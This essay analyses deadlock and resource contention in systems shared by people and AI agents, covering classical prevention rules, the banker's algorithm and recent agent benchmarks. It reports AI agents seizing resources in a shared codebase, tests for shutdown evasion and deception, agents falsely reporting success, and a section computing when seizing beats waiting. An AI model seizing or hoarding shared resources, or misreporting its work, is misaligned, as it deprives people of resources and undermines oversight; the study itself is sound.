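An agent that chooses which resources to claim can cause deadlocks that a program would not, but it can also escape some that would trap a program. In the 1971 example, task T1 cannot decide to do without the disk. An agent waiting for the company's test server might instead try its table layout on a small copy of the database, which would break the loop.

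### Why a strong agent would seize instead of wait

Deadlock requires claimants that wait. An agent that could take what it needed, and cared only about the result, would often have no reason to. A simple calculation shows when. Let V be the value of the resource to the agent, p the chance that an attempt to seize it succeeds, c the cost of trying, and q the chance that waiting works. Seizing is better than waiting when

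pV − c > qV

Suppose V is 10, c is 3 and p is 0.6, so that seizing is worth 3. In an ordinary queue with a 90% chance of being served, waiting is worth 9, and the agent waits. In a deadlock that nobody will break, q is zero, so waiting is worth nothing. The agent now does better by seizing than by waiting, though its goal and abilities haven't changed. It might do better still by giving up what it holds or asking a person for help, if it values those options at more than 3.

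An agent that recognises a deadlock has more reason to seize resources than one that thinks it is in a queue. Strong instrumental convergence predicts seizure more than it predicts deadlock. The agents most likely to end up in a lasting deadlock are those that want resources enough to keep them but are unable or unwilling to take more. In the conflict over one codebase, the agents were able to seize resources and did so.

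### What tests of language models have found

Language models can use too many resources for two different reasons. In *task-driven overuse*, an agent consumes more than it should because its instructions set no limit or because it works badly. In *hoarding*, it gathers or keeps resources beyond what its present task needs. Only hoarding is good evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents in Anthropic's experiment that flooded a queue with requests showed task-driven overuse, because they did so only to get a turn for their jobs.

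The best-known test aimed at the thesis itself, InstrumentalEval, does not separate the two. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies it to saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 from different points in its training. The test has six parts, which look for reasoning associated with:

- evading shutdown;
- hacking computer systems;
- running copies of itself;
- hiding unwanted behaviour;
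- appearing aligned for strategic reasons;
- deception.

Another model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the *instrumental rate* is based on how many scores pass 0.5, so a response just above 0.5 counts the same as a blatant one. Running copies comes closest to hoarding, since copies use computing power, but the test doesn't check whether a model would return a server it had finished with. The paper cautions that such responses do not show that a model has a matching internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other contexts.

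In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents with real tools in *Agents of Chaos*. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account and chat access, and could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. The 11 resulting case studies include agents that consumed resources uncontrollably and agents that made a service unavailable to others.

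An agent can overuse resources without any drive to acquire them, as one problem from the set-up period shows. An agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate, but nobody had told it when a message counted as dealt with, so it answered the same messages again and again. Its owner eventually fixed this by restricting it to unread mail. An agent set on hoarding resources would presumably have been harder to correct.

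Two other observations point away from hoarding. The agents could keep working without a person, for example through a background check every 30 minutes, but they rarely used this ability to pursue their own goals and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. In another case, someone other than its owner pressed an agent to delete an email. The agent found that it had no tool for this, so it reset its local email set-up after the person had twice approved that plan, and it lost access to its own mail. The thesis would lead us to expect some reluctance to destroy a useful resource, but this agent did it to satisfy a stranger.

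We can't tell from the study how often any of this happens, because Shapira and colleagues set out to establish that such failures exist, and their testers were trying to cause them. The agents' passivity is also weak evidence about how more capable models would behave. The Mythos 5 agents that fought in a shared folder were far from passive, but they were fighting over resources they were using at the time, which is not clear evidence of hoarding.

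A simple, more direct test would give an agent access to ten servers for a task that needs two. The tester would record how many it takes, tell it that the task is over, and record how many it returns. Using extra servers and then returning them would indicate overuse, while keeping them would indicate hoarding. Repeating the test while someone else is waiting for servers would show whether the agent takes other people's needs into account.

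### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should behave. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways. It also asks Claude not to undermine the ability of its legitimate overseers, such as Anthropic, to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Claude may object or decline to take part, but it should not resist by deception or sabotage.

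The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out self-preservation, evading shutdown and accumulating computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves. But instrumental convergence is about means, and an agent that gathers servers to finish a report faster is not treating them as an end. Another part of the Model Spec covers that case better by requiring an agent to stay within an agreed scope, which should address side effects such as resource use and set a point at which the work must stop.

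Such documents describe a developer's aims, which a model can fail to meet. For example, Anthropic reported the fight in the shared folder five months after it published the constitution. The documents are most useful to people running shared systems as a standard to test models against. A model that keeps a server after its owner has asked for it back is breaking its developer's rules, whatever its reasons.

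### Assessing a particular agent

The theorems are most useful when nothing is known about an agent's goal. The people who run an agent usually know its instructions, its permissions and something of its record, and they can ask more specific questions:

1. **When is the task finished, and how much should it take?** If nobody can say, the agent can't be expected to know either.
2. **What can the agent take without asking?** Count any passwords it could find and use, as well as the permissions it was given.
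3. **What does holding a resource cost it?** If the answer is nothing, expect it to hold while it waits.
4. **What has it done with resources it no longer needed?** Logs from finished tasks are better evidence than the agent's own account, since Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting success when the state of the system showed otherwise.
5. **Does it give a resource back when somebody entitled to it asks?** Test this when little is at stake, and again when the agent is close to finishing, because it then has the most to lose.

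If the agent holding the lock on the orders table has been told to try one new layout and report back, its need for the table is modest and has a clear end. If it also has no administrator rights and has returned locks promptly before, the company can treat it much like an ordinary program. If it has instead been told to keep the table well organised, its need is open-ended, and somebody else has to decide how long it may hold the lock. If it also has administrator rights, the company should deal with those first, because the agent could use them to get around a rule about waiting.

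## Preventing deadlock by removing one of its conditions

The classical rules for prevention, which makes one of the four conditions impossible, come from IBM's work on OS/360, an operating system of the 1960s. Its designers at first let jobs compete fairly freely for resources, and deadlocks kept turning up, most of them over main memory. In 1968, Havender, in *Avoiding deadlock in multitasking systems*, gave designers four rules:

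- request resources in the same order in every task;
- request everything together, and start only when all of it has arrived;
- if holding one resource might block another, release it first and then request both together;
- when refused, do something else instead of waiting with resources in hand.

Coffman and colleagues later matched the first three rules to the conditions they remove: circular wait, hold and wait, and no preemption. The list has no separate rule for removing mutual exclusion. They thought some resources would always require it, since two tasks cannot safely update one file at the same time. For some other resources, though, it is the easiest condition to remove.

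### Copying or dividing the resource

Two claimants can't block each other over a resource if each has its own. Anthropic has described a set-up in which each coding agent works on a private copy of the code and sends its finished work to a central copy. To avoid duplicating work, each agent claims a task by writing a text file named after the task. Only one agent can hold each task, but an agent that has a task and needs no other claim still can't be part of a loop of claimants waiting for each other.

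Copying a resource can move the contention elsewhere. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a project at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in which hundreds of agents built a web browser. Each agent had its own copy of the code, but they all shared one large machine, and the disk became the bottleneck when hundreds of them compiled the program at once. Git and Cargo, two standard programming tools, also use shared locks, which matter little with one user but become significant with several hundred agents. Private copies must also eventually be merged. When Lin's team required every change to be completely correct before merging it, work slowed badly, so they accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggest a clean-up before release.

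Claimants can sometimes share the original resource. In OS/360, users declared whether each job needed a file exclusively or could share it, and any number of jobs sharing a file could run together. The equivalent for an AI agent is read access by default and write access only to the files it has to change.

Some resources can't be duplicated, such as a reviewer or a company's only live website, but people can divide a reviewer's week, a budget or a supply of electricity into quotas. Each claimant then has its own share and never waits for anyone else's. The drawback is that one claimant may run out while another's share goes unused.

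### Asking for everything at once

Under this rule, a claimant holds nothing while it waits, so no other claimant can be waiting for it. This means no loop can form.

OS/360 applied the rule to files by listing, as each job entered the system, every file the job would use. *OptiMA* (Çalıkyılmaz, Groppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for large groups of agents that does much the same. Its example is a trip planner in which one agent books museum tickets and another books tours. Both need the payment service and the calendar, which can each handle only one agent at a time. The framework groups the steps of a booking into a *transaction*, a unit of work that either finishes completely or does not count. Before a transaction starts, the framework locks every exclusive tool the transaction will use and keeps the locks until the transaction ends.

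The museum agent holds the payment service for that long because, if it released the service as soon as it had paid, the tour agent could buy a ticket for the same afternoon before the museum visit appeared in the calendar. Çalıkyılmaz and colleagues also rejected methods that let transactions run freely and cancel the ones that clash, because some actions, such as buying a ticket, cannot be undone.

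Coffman and colleagues warned that resources may sit unused for long periods under this rule. The rule can also cause starvation, because a claimant that needs five busy resources may never find all five free while claimants with smaller needs keep going ahead of it.

Requesting everything up front is also difficult for agents because they often discover what they need along the way. Splitting the work into short stages partly solves this. The agent requests everything it needs for one stage, finishes it, releases everything and then requests the next set. Shorter stages waste less, but other claimants can change things between stages, so the agent must recheck anything it read earlier before relying on it.

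### Letting go when refused

If a claimant releases its resources when a request is refused, it holds nothing that others could be waiting for. Coffman and colleagues count this as removing the "no preemption" condition, because the claimant loses its resources before it has finished with them. The claimant still releases them itself, though, and taking resources by force raises separate problems.

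The rule wastes little work when the claimant can easily save its place and return to it. An agent that has booked a reviewer for two o'clock and then can't get the test server can cancel the booking with almost no work lost, if it does so before the reviewer starts reading. Releasing a half-changed file is riskier. Havender rejected the rule for files in OS/360 because a job might read a file in its first step and write the updated version in its last. If the job released the file in between, another job could change it and the final version would be wrong. An agent halfway through reorganising a company's orders table faces the same risk.

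If two claimants both release their resources and retry, livelock is again a risk. Havender's advice to do something else helps. It suits AI agents better than it suited the programs of 1968, which could take an alternative only if their author had written one.

### Taking resources in a fixed order

Under the remaining rule, every resource has a number, and a claimant may request only resources numbered higher than any they already hold.

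To see why this rules out a circular wait, suppose one did arise among claimants C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ, each waiting for the next, with Cₖ waiting for C₁. Let r₁ be the number of the resource that C₁ wants and C₂ holds, let r₂ be the number of the one that C₂ wants and C₃ holds, and so on, up to rₖ, which Cₖ wants and C₁ holds. C₂ holds r₁ and has requested r₂, so the rule requires r₁ < r₂. Applying the rule to each claimant in turn gives

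r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ < r₁

which would make r₁ smaller than itself. The loop is therefore impossible.

Interchangeable units of a resource share one number, and a claimant must request all the units it wants of that type in a single step. Otherwise two claimants that each need the same two test machines could take one each and wait forever for the other machine.

A fixed order wastes less than asking for everything at once, because claimants can take resources as they need them, and they normally lose no finished work. But the order may not match the order in which a claimant needs things. In the earlier example, a developer held the test server and needed the lock on the orders table, while an agent held the lock and needed the server. If the company makes the lock number 1 and the server number 2, the agent already takes them in the right order. The developer, however, has to take the lock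 before the server, and so keeps everyone else out of the table for the whole test, although the change to the table comes at the end. If the numbers are reversed, the agent has to hold the server while it reorganises the table. Whoever sets the order therefore decides who is inconvenienced. It seems sensible to number the scarcest resources highest, so that claimants take them last and hold them for the shortest time.

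If a claimant already holds higher-numbered resources when it finds that it needs a lower-numbered one, it must release the higher ones and start again. This will happen to agents more often than to ordinary programs.

A program can also break a fixed order by keeping resources from an earlier step. The part of OS/360 that started jobs had to obtain files, a region of memory and devices such as tape drives. The designers considered having it always obtain devices before memory. But a job ran in several steps, and the routine that obtained devices for the next step ran in memory left over from the previous one. From the second step on, the system would have held memory while requesting devices, which reversed the order and made deadlock possible. The final design obtained files first, then memory, then devices. An agent could make the same mistake by keeping a lock from an earlier task, so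 the check has to cover everything the agent holds, not just what it took for the current task.

OptiMA also uses a fixed order, even though its transactions acquire all their locks before they start. They acquire the locks one at a time, so two transactions that need the same locks could block each other if they took them in different orders. The framework therefore numbers the tools and takes their locks in ascending order.

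### Language models as dining philosophers

These rules work if every claimant follows them. *DPBench* tests whether language models avoid deadlock without a rule and whether they follow one when they have it. It uses Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, in which each philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat.

In the main version, five agents running the same model sit at the table. On each turn, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks automatically eats, then puts them down. A run lasts at most 30 turns. It counts as a deadlock if the agents ever hold all the forks but none has two, or if the turns run out before every agent has eaten a target number of meals.

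The table gives the results when all five agents act at the same time and cannot talk, with 20 or 30 runs for each model. The "random" player picks its actions by chance.

| Player | Runs ending in deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per turn, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.455 |
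| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |

No model had a lower deadlock rate than random play, though the intervals for GPT-5.2 and the random player overlap. The likely reason is that copies of one model act alike, and if all five grab the left fork on the first turn, they are stuck. Random players make different choices by chance. Three of the models still served more meals than the random players, so random play was not better at the task.

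The benchmark also defines deadlock more loosely than deadlock theory does. An agent holding one fork can always release it on the next turn, so the agents in some of these runs may have been able to break the standstill.

When the agents acted one at a time, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random player never deadlocked. Claude deadlocked in 60% of runs and Grok in 25%, mainly because they waited too much and ran out of time. Across all the one-at-a-time runs, about 36% of Claude's actions were waits, compared with 11% of Gemini's.

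The rest of the study focuses on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the worst deadlock rate, and on changes to the rules of the game. Letting each agent send one message before acting made little difference, and 86.7% of runs still ended in deadlock. With three rounds of messages, none of 20 runs deadlocked. The agents apparently needed the extra rounds to settle who would do what, although they carried out their stated plans only 76.2% of the time. Five rounds did no better, with one deadlock in 20 runs. Giving the agents a memory of recent turns had no clear effect. Seating ten agents instead of five cut the deadlock rate to 10%, partly because ten agents are less likely to all end up holding exactly one fork.

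Changing the instructions worked as well as three rounds of talk and cost no extra calls to the model. The default prompt already asked the agents to avoid deadlock and explained what it was. Adding a paragraph of strategy had these effects:

| Added instruction | Runs ending in deadlock | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| Predict what your neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
| Sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing | 0% | 0.275 |
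| Even seats take the right fork first, odd seats the left | 0% | 0.733 |

*DPBench* calls the last of these "resource ordering", although the prompt numbers the seats, not the forks. With five seats, the effect is the same. If fork 0 lies to the right of seat 0, fork 1 to the right of seat 1 and so on, every agent that obeys takes its two forks in the order they appear in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. The proof above therefore applies, and a deadlock would have been possible only if some agent had disobeyed, so the experiment measured whether the agents followed the instruction.

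None of the 20 runs with the seating rule deadlocked, but a true deadlock rate of up to about 16% would be consistent with that result. The runs also all produced the same number of meals, 22 in 30 turns, so they are closer to one run repeated than to 20 separate trials. *DPBench* concludes that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines the outcome. That seems too strong, because deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% across five models under one protocol, and the study tried the different prompts on only one of them. Models released since the study may have quite different rates.

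### From a rule in a prompt to a rule in the system

Cursor had much less success with locks. Before giving workers their own copies of the code, the company let agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from claiming the same task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, failed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents spent most of their time waiting and got through only about as much as two or three would have. Better prompts did not solve these problems.

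A paragraph of instructions worked in *DPBench*'s dinner-table task but not for Cursor's agents, probably because the dinner-table task was simpler. *DPBench* offered four actions and at most 30 turns, and it put the forks down for an agent that had eaten. Cursor's agents had to remember the lock during long, difficult programming work. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) notes that models in general follow an instruction only with some probability. A model will usually follow a three-step recipe but may not satisfy twenty rules at once. Having a program carry out the rule avoids relying on the model to follow it.

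Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, compared telling agents about a limit with enforcing it. The agents worked in a team, with a planner, an executor that ran commands and a verifier that checked the result. All three used the same model, gpt-6-sol. On one task, the team as a whole could run 20 commands. Heng tried several arrangements, with five runs of each:

- **No help with the limit.** All five teams overspent, running between 57 and 72 commands.
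- **A live count of the commands used.** The median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over.
- **A program that kept the count and refused the 21st command.** No team went over. The program turned down between one and 32 further attempts in each run.
- **Separate quotas, with 14 commands for the executor and six for the verifier.** No team went over.

The result is relevant to any rule that limits what claimants take from a common supply, although overspending a budget isn't itself a deadlock, because nobody has to wait. Heng gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10. Either can spend six and stay within the budget, but if both do, they spend 12. If each agent checks only its own spending, neither will notice. Heng proposes giving every shared limit an owner that can refuse requests, or dividing the limit into shares. The live count showed some teams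 the total, so missing information can't fully explain why those teams overspent.

Refusing commands did not seem to hurt the work. Teams with an enforced limit scored 0.874 on average for progress, against 0.860 for those that had no help with the limit. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but Heng had switched off another check for them, so the comparison isn't fair. These results come from only five runs of each arrangement, on one task and with one model.

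An owner that can refuse requests is useful only if it controls the resource that is running out. An earlier attempt failed because the enforcing program counted entries in an internal ledger, while the limit that mattered was on commands. The program made no difference to the results, and teams ran up to 67 commands against a limit of 20.

### Workflows that cannot stall

Many groups of agents follow a *workflow*, a plan fixed in advance for who does what and who passes work to whom. A designer can then see some of the wait-for relations before anything runs and check them for problems. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 problem reports from 13 popular workflow frameworks and traced 783 of them to faults in the logic of the workflow. One of their six categories covers workflows in which a necessary step never becomes ready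 to run, or a cycle has no way out. In one case, an analysing agent and a checking agent passed work back and forth endlessly and ran up a bill of $47,000. This was closer to a livelock than a deadlock, because both agents stayed busy.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that searches a workflow for such faults before it runs. In a test on 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, covering all six categories, 91% of its warnings were right, and it found 84% of the faults. The tool also found 36 previously unreported faults in real workflows. Because it missed about one fault in six in the test, it can't guarantee that a workflow has none.

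*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) offers a guarantee against deadlocks in which an agent waits for a message that nobody will send. The designer writes a single script for the whole group, and software derives each agent's program from it. Every message in the script produces both a step that sends it and a step that receives it, so the designer can't write a script that contains this kind of deadlock.

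Choices are the difficult part. In one example, a planner decides whether a person should review a plan, and a coordinator must combine the review with the final result. If the planner skips the review and the coordinator isn't notified, it will wait forever. The software therefore adds a message from the participant making a choice to every participant whose work depends on it. Bollig and colleagues proved that any partly completed run of such a group can still finish properly, and checked the proof by computer. The result also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running, because the model only has to produce a valid script. A script can require a person's approval before an agent acts, and the derived programs keep that order.

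The guarantee covers messages, not what happens inside each step, so the workflow still waits if the reviewer goes on holiday. It also doesn't cover resources outside the script. Two workflows that are each safe on their own could still deadlock by locking the same two files in opposite orders, so a designer needs a rule for shared resources as well as a sound script.

### Which rules a system can enforce

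Coffman and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply any of these rules. The designer can build the rule into the system, so that no task can break it, or leave it as a convention for every program to follow. OS/360 did some of each. It obtained resources for new jobs in a fixed order, but programs could still create a circular wait with its queueing commands.

With an agent that tends to gather resources and keep them, conventions are a poor bet. The rules differ in how far a system can do without the agent's cooperation:

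| Rule | What the system can enforce | What still depends on the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Copy or divide the resource | Separate workspaces; quotas with refusal | Little, if it cannot reach anyone else's share |
| Ask for everything at once | Refusal of any request after the start | Asking only for what it needs |
| Let go when refused | Nothing, short of taking the resource by force | The release itself |
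| Take resources in a fixed order | Refusal of any request out of order | Finishing, and then releasing |

A resource-seeking agent may request more than it needs if it has to ask for everything at once. If it can't ask again later, it has good reason to request anything that might prove useful, and the system can't tell a cautious request from a greedy one. OptiMA largely avoids this because a designer writes a template for each kind of transaction, which determines the tools it will use. For less predictable work, a person could approve the agent's list, or the agent could pay for each hour it holds a resource.

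A fixed order for acquiring resources requires much less trust. A program can enforce it by checking only what a claimant holds and what it is requesting. The agent's motives don't matter, provided it can't bypass the program.

Agents that can start other agents can get around the ordering rule, possibly without meaning to. Suppose an agent holds the test server, number 2, and finds that it needs the lock, number 1. The rule forbids it to request the lock, so it starts a helper, which holds nothing and may request anything, and waits for the helper to report back. But a developer already has the lock and is waiting for the server, as the rule allows. The helper waits for the developer, the developer waits for the agent, and the agent waits for the helper. They are deadlocked even though every request obeyed the order. Havender noticed the underlying problem in 1968. An operating system can't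 detect every wait, since a task may be waiting for an event without the system knowing which other task will cause it. Counting an agent and all its helpers as one claimant prevents this deadlock, because the program then refuses the helper's request.

Resource ordering also guarantees only that some claimant can always proceed. Others can still starve while waiting for an agent that never finishes, such as the one told to keep the orders table well organised. Preventing starvation requires a limit on how long a claimant may hold a resource, and a way to take it back.

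People have to follow the order too. The proof holds only if every claimant on a loop does, and a single exception can bring deadlock back. If a senior engineer is allowed to take the test server first and ask for the lock later, that engineer and an agent that follows the order can end up waiting for each other.

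## Avoiding deadlock by granting only safe requests

Requiring claimants to request resources in a fixed order rules out some harmless requests. Avoidance allows requests in any order and refuses only those that could leave someone unable to finish, but it depends on knowing each claimant's maximum need in advance.

### The banker's algorithm

Dijkstra published the best-known method in 1965, in *Cooperating sequential processes*, and explained it through a banker who lends florins from a fixed capital. Each customer names a maximum at the start and may borrow and repay freely up to that amount. The banker may make a customer wait for the next florin but promises to lend it eventually. In return, customers who get the florins they ask for must finish their transactions and repay everything within a finite time.

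A simpler rule would be to admit claimants only while their maxima add up to no more than the total supply. Dijkstra called this "unnecessarily restrictive", because it treats every claimant as if it held its maximum from start to finish. The banker's algorithm instead uses each claimant's remaining need:

remaining need = maximum − amount held

When a request arrives, the manager does the following:

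1. Pretend to grant the request and work out what would still be free.
2. Look for a claimant whose remaining need is no more than what is free.
3. Assume that this claimant finishes, and add everything it holds to what is free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining claimants. If all of them can finish on paper, grant the request. If the search gets stuck, make the claimant wait.

A *safe state* is an allocation from which every claimant can finish in some order, even if each goes on to need its maximum. Any other allocation is unsafe. Refusing a request leaves the allocation unchanged, so a manager who starts in a safe state and grants only requests that lead to another safe state stays in one.

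A single failed search is enough to show that a state is unsafe, so the manager doesn't have to try every possible order. Dijkstra (1982) proves this in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm*. Suppose the search gets stuck with a group of claimants, each of which needs more than is free. In any other order, one member of the group would have to finish before the others. By then only claimants outside the group could have returned anything, so no more would be free than when the search got stuck, which was too little for any member of the group. The check is therefore quick, and Coffman and colleagues report that the work grows with the square of the number of claimants.

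### Twelve computing nodes

Suppose a company has 12 computing nodes, which a human team shares with two AI agents. Three nodes are free.

| Claimant | Holds | Maximum | Remaining need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Agent A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The numbers come from a standard textbook example about tape drives, also used in teaching material from Mustansiriyah University (2020). Any two of the maxima add up to more than 12, so the simpler rule would make the claimants run one at a time, while the banker's algorithm can let all three run together.

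The allocation is safe because A, the team and B can all finish, in that order. Agent A needs at most two more nodes, and three are free. When A finishes, it returns its nodes, which leaves five free. That is just enough for the team to finish and return its nodes, which leaves ten free. B needs seven, so it can then finish too.

Now B asks for one more node. If the manager agreed, B would hold three and might need six more, and two would be free. A could still finish, which would leave four free. But the team might need five more and B might need six, so neither would be guaranteed to finish. Because that state is unsafe, the manager makes B wait even though three nodes are idle.

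A system in an unsafe state can still avoid deadlock. In a textbook chapter on deadlocks, the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum points out that a claimant might return something before asking for more, and B might never need all nine nodes. But the manager could no longer guarantee that everyone would finish.

B may have to wait a long time. As long as the team holds more than three nodes, B cannot reach nine, so the team has to be able to finish first. The team may need ten nodes, which leaves two for B, so B can't have a third until the team finishes or hands some of its nodes back.

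If the manager serves requests strictly in order of arrival, this wait can turn into a deadlock. Suppose B's request is at the front of the queue and one from A is behind it. A then waits behind B, B waits for the team, and the team may eventually need the nodes that A would have returned. Coffman and colleagues warn about such artificial deadlocks. To avoid them, the manager should first identify the safe requests, then decide which of those to serve first.

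### More than one kind of resource

The computer scientist A. N. Habermann developed a version for several kinds of resource. Each claimant declares the most it will need of each kind, and the manager counts a claimant as able to finish only if enough of every kind is free.

Suppose the team and the agents also share two reviewers. The team has one and may need both. B has the other and needs no more. A has none and may need one. If we consider only reviewers, the state is safe because B can finish first, then A, then the team. If we consider only nodes, it is also safe because A can finish first. But A may now have to wait for a reviewer, B and the team hold both, and neither can be sure of finishing with only three free nodes, so the combined state is unsafe. If one manager handles the nodes and another handles the reviewers, both can follow the algorithm correctly and still allow a deadlock.

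Habermann's version also refuses some requests that would have been harmless. B might be planning to return its third node before the team needs its tenth, but the manager knows only B's maximum. Coffman and colleagues compare this with a model in which the manager knows every step of every task and can tell exactly when a deadlock has become unavoidable. That version refuses fewer harmless requests but usually needs a longer search.

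### What false claims do

The manager must rely on the maxima that claimants declare. Suppose A needs at most four nodes but declares six. Its remaining need now appears to be four, but only three nodes are free, so the search fails at its first step. The allocation is as safe as before, but it looks unsafe. A manager who had the false figure from the start would have refused an earlier request, such as B's for its second node.

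After that refusal, the team would have five nodes, A two and B one, and four would be free. If A had declared its true maximum, the manager could give one more node to any of the three. The false maximum gives A priority over the people, because the manager then has to refuse the team and B but can still give a node to A. After receiving it, A would need at most three more, and three would be free.

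In this example, a larger exaggeration would backfire. If A declared 12 before it held anything, while the team held five nodes and B held one, the manager could give A only one node. A second would leave four free, too few to guarantee that any of the three could finish. A modest exaggeration is also harder to detect.

Declaring too little is more dangerous. Suppose B needs nine nodes but declares five. When it asks for a third, it appears to need only two more afterwards, and two would be free. The grant looks safe, but the same grant made the state unsafe when B declared all nine.

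The result then depends on how the manager responds when B exceeds its claim. Suppose A finishes, and B reaches five nodes and asks for a sixth. In the lecture notes for NYU's *Operating Systems* (2002), the manager aborts such a process, which would free B's nodes for the team but waste B's work. In an operating-systems course at the University of Virginia, the process gets an error instead. B could then keep its five nodes, unable to finish, leaving only two free for the team, which needs five.

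B may have made an honest mistake. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on each of 500 programming tasks. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and all eight models tended to underestimate. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Unlike nodes, tokens can't be returned once an agent has used them.

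People may not supply a better figure. In the same study, experts' ratings of how long a task would take a programmer were only weakly related to the number of tokens agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

### Making honest claims pay

One way to discourage exaggeration is to charge for every node an agent declares. But a charge also gives the agent a reason to declare too little. Let c be the charge for each declared node, and p the cost to the agent of each node it turns out to need but did not declare. Declaring one more node is worthwhile as long as

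P(need exceeds the declared amount) × p > c

An agent that minimises its costs therefore stops raising its declaration when the probability that it is too low falls to c/p. If c is 1 and p is 20, the agent accepts a 5% chance of declaring too little. The banker's algorithm needs a true maximum, so a charge that discourages exaggeration also makes some of the algorithm's guarantees false. Without the charge, the agent has no reason to declare too little, but nothing discourages it from exaggerating.

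Charging only for the nodes used doesn't solve this, because an exaggerated claim then costs nothing. Bai and colleagues nevertheless expect charging by use to remain the most practical way to price agents, because agents' costs are hard to predict. Any charge also has to fall on someone who minds paying it, probably the agent's owner. Even then, a department with a large budget could crowd out everyone else.

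A hard cap stops an agent from taking more than it declared, but it protects the others only if an agent that needs more must also give back what it holds. The cap doesn't stop agents from overstating their needs and may encourage them to, because an agent that could lose its work by declaring too little has good reason to declare more than it expects to need.

Caps work especially badly when an agent's needs change quickly. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the memory coding agents used in 144 runs. In the most extreme case, an agent averaged 264 MB but briefly needed 4,060 MB. They calculate that a cap set at the peak would waste over 90% of the memory, while a cap set at the average would make the system kill the agent's work during a burst.

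Zheng and colleagues propose letting the agent say, before each command, whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little. The system sets a limit for that command, measures what it uses and, if the command fails for lack of memory, tells the agent so that it can try something smaller. Predicting the needs of one command should be easier than predicting those of a whole task. The test replayed recorded memory use, so it showed how well the limits worked but not whether agents would declare their needs honestly. Declarations for single commands also can't replace an overall maximum if the agent keeps resources from one command to the next.

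An auditor can compare what an agent declared with what it used, but a declared maximum describes the worst case, which may be rare. If an honest agent needs its full claim in one run out of 20, there is a 36% chance that it won't need the full claim in any of 20 audited runs. The auditor would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. An agent that knew about the audit could also use extra nodes to justify its claim. Developers' documents that limit agents to what a task needs give the auditor a standard, but not the number of nodes a particular task needs.

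A cap limits the damage from a claim that is too low, while a small charge and regular audits discourage claims that are too high. Even with all three, an agent may not know its needs in advance.

### Is avoidance a good model for living with agents?

The main advantage of avoidance is that people always have a way to finish, whatever the agents' goals are. This guarantee depends on true maximum claims and the return of resources, but it doesn't require agents to care about the team. Avoidance also gives a refused agent less reason to seize a node, as long as the agent believes its turn will come.

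*Comments on prevention of system deadlocks*, a published response to Habermann's method, shows that a system can avoid deadlock and still leave some processes waiting for ever. Suppose three nodes are free and the team requests the last five it needs all at once. A finishes, which leaves five nodes free, but a new agent with the same needs as A arrives and takes two before the team gets them. Granting the new agent's request is safe because it restores the original allocation. If this keeps happening, the team never finishes, although in theory it always could. NYU's remedy is to stop admitting new processes from time to time until all those already present have finished.

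Tanenbaum objects that the number of claimants keeps changing. NYU considers this less serious, because a new claimant whose maximum fits within the total supply can simply go last in the existing order. That doesn't work if agent A, which is first in the order, starts a helper and waits for its result. The helper can't go last, because A can't finish without it. The manager would have to include the helper's needs in A's maximum from the start, but the need for a helper may not be clear by then.

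A safe state can also become unsafe without any new request if resources are lost. If one of the three free nodes breaks down, A can still finish, but only four nodes will then be free, and the team may need five.

A more serious weakness is that the algorithm depends on claimants returning what they borrow. If A takes its full four nodes and keeps them after finishing, one node is free, and neither the team nor B can be sure of finishing. A fault can have the same effect as hoarding. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) examined more than 40,000 problem reports from six agent frameworks and found that one recurring cause of unresponsive systems was "zombie" processes, which have stopped doing useful work but still occupy a place. In the paper's tests, the ordinary set-up left 29 zombie agents, while a resource manager that cleared them left none. The banker's algorithm has no such step, so a manager using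 it would also need the power to reclaim resources.

Finally, refusing requests leaves capacity unused. A manager could overbook, as airlines do, assuming that claimants will not all need their maximum at once. UCLA's *Deadlock Avoidance* explains that most operating systems don't overbook because they might then have to kill running processes. Coffman and colleagues also warn of "near deadlock", in which work continues only if the manager grants requests from one task at a time. For example, if the team holds six nodes, A holds three and B holds two, the last free node can safely go only to A.

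### Has anyone used it?

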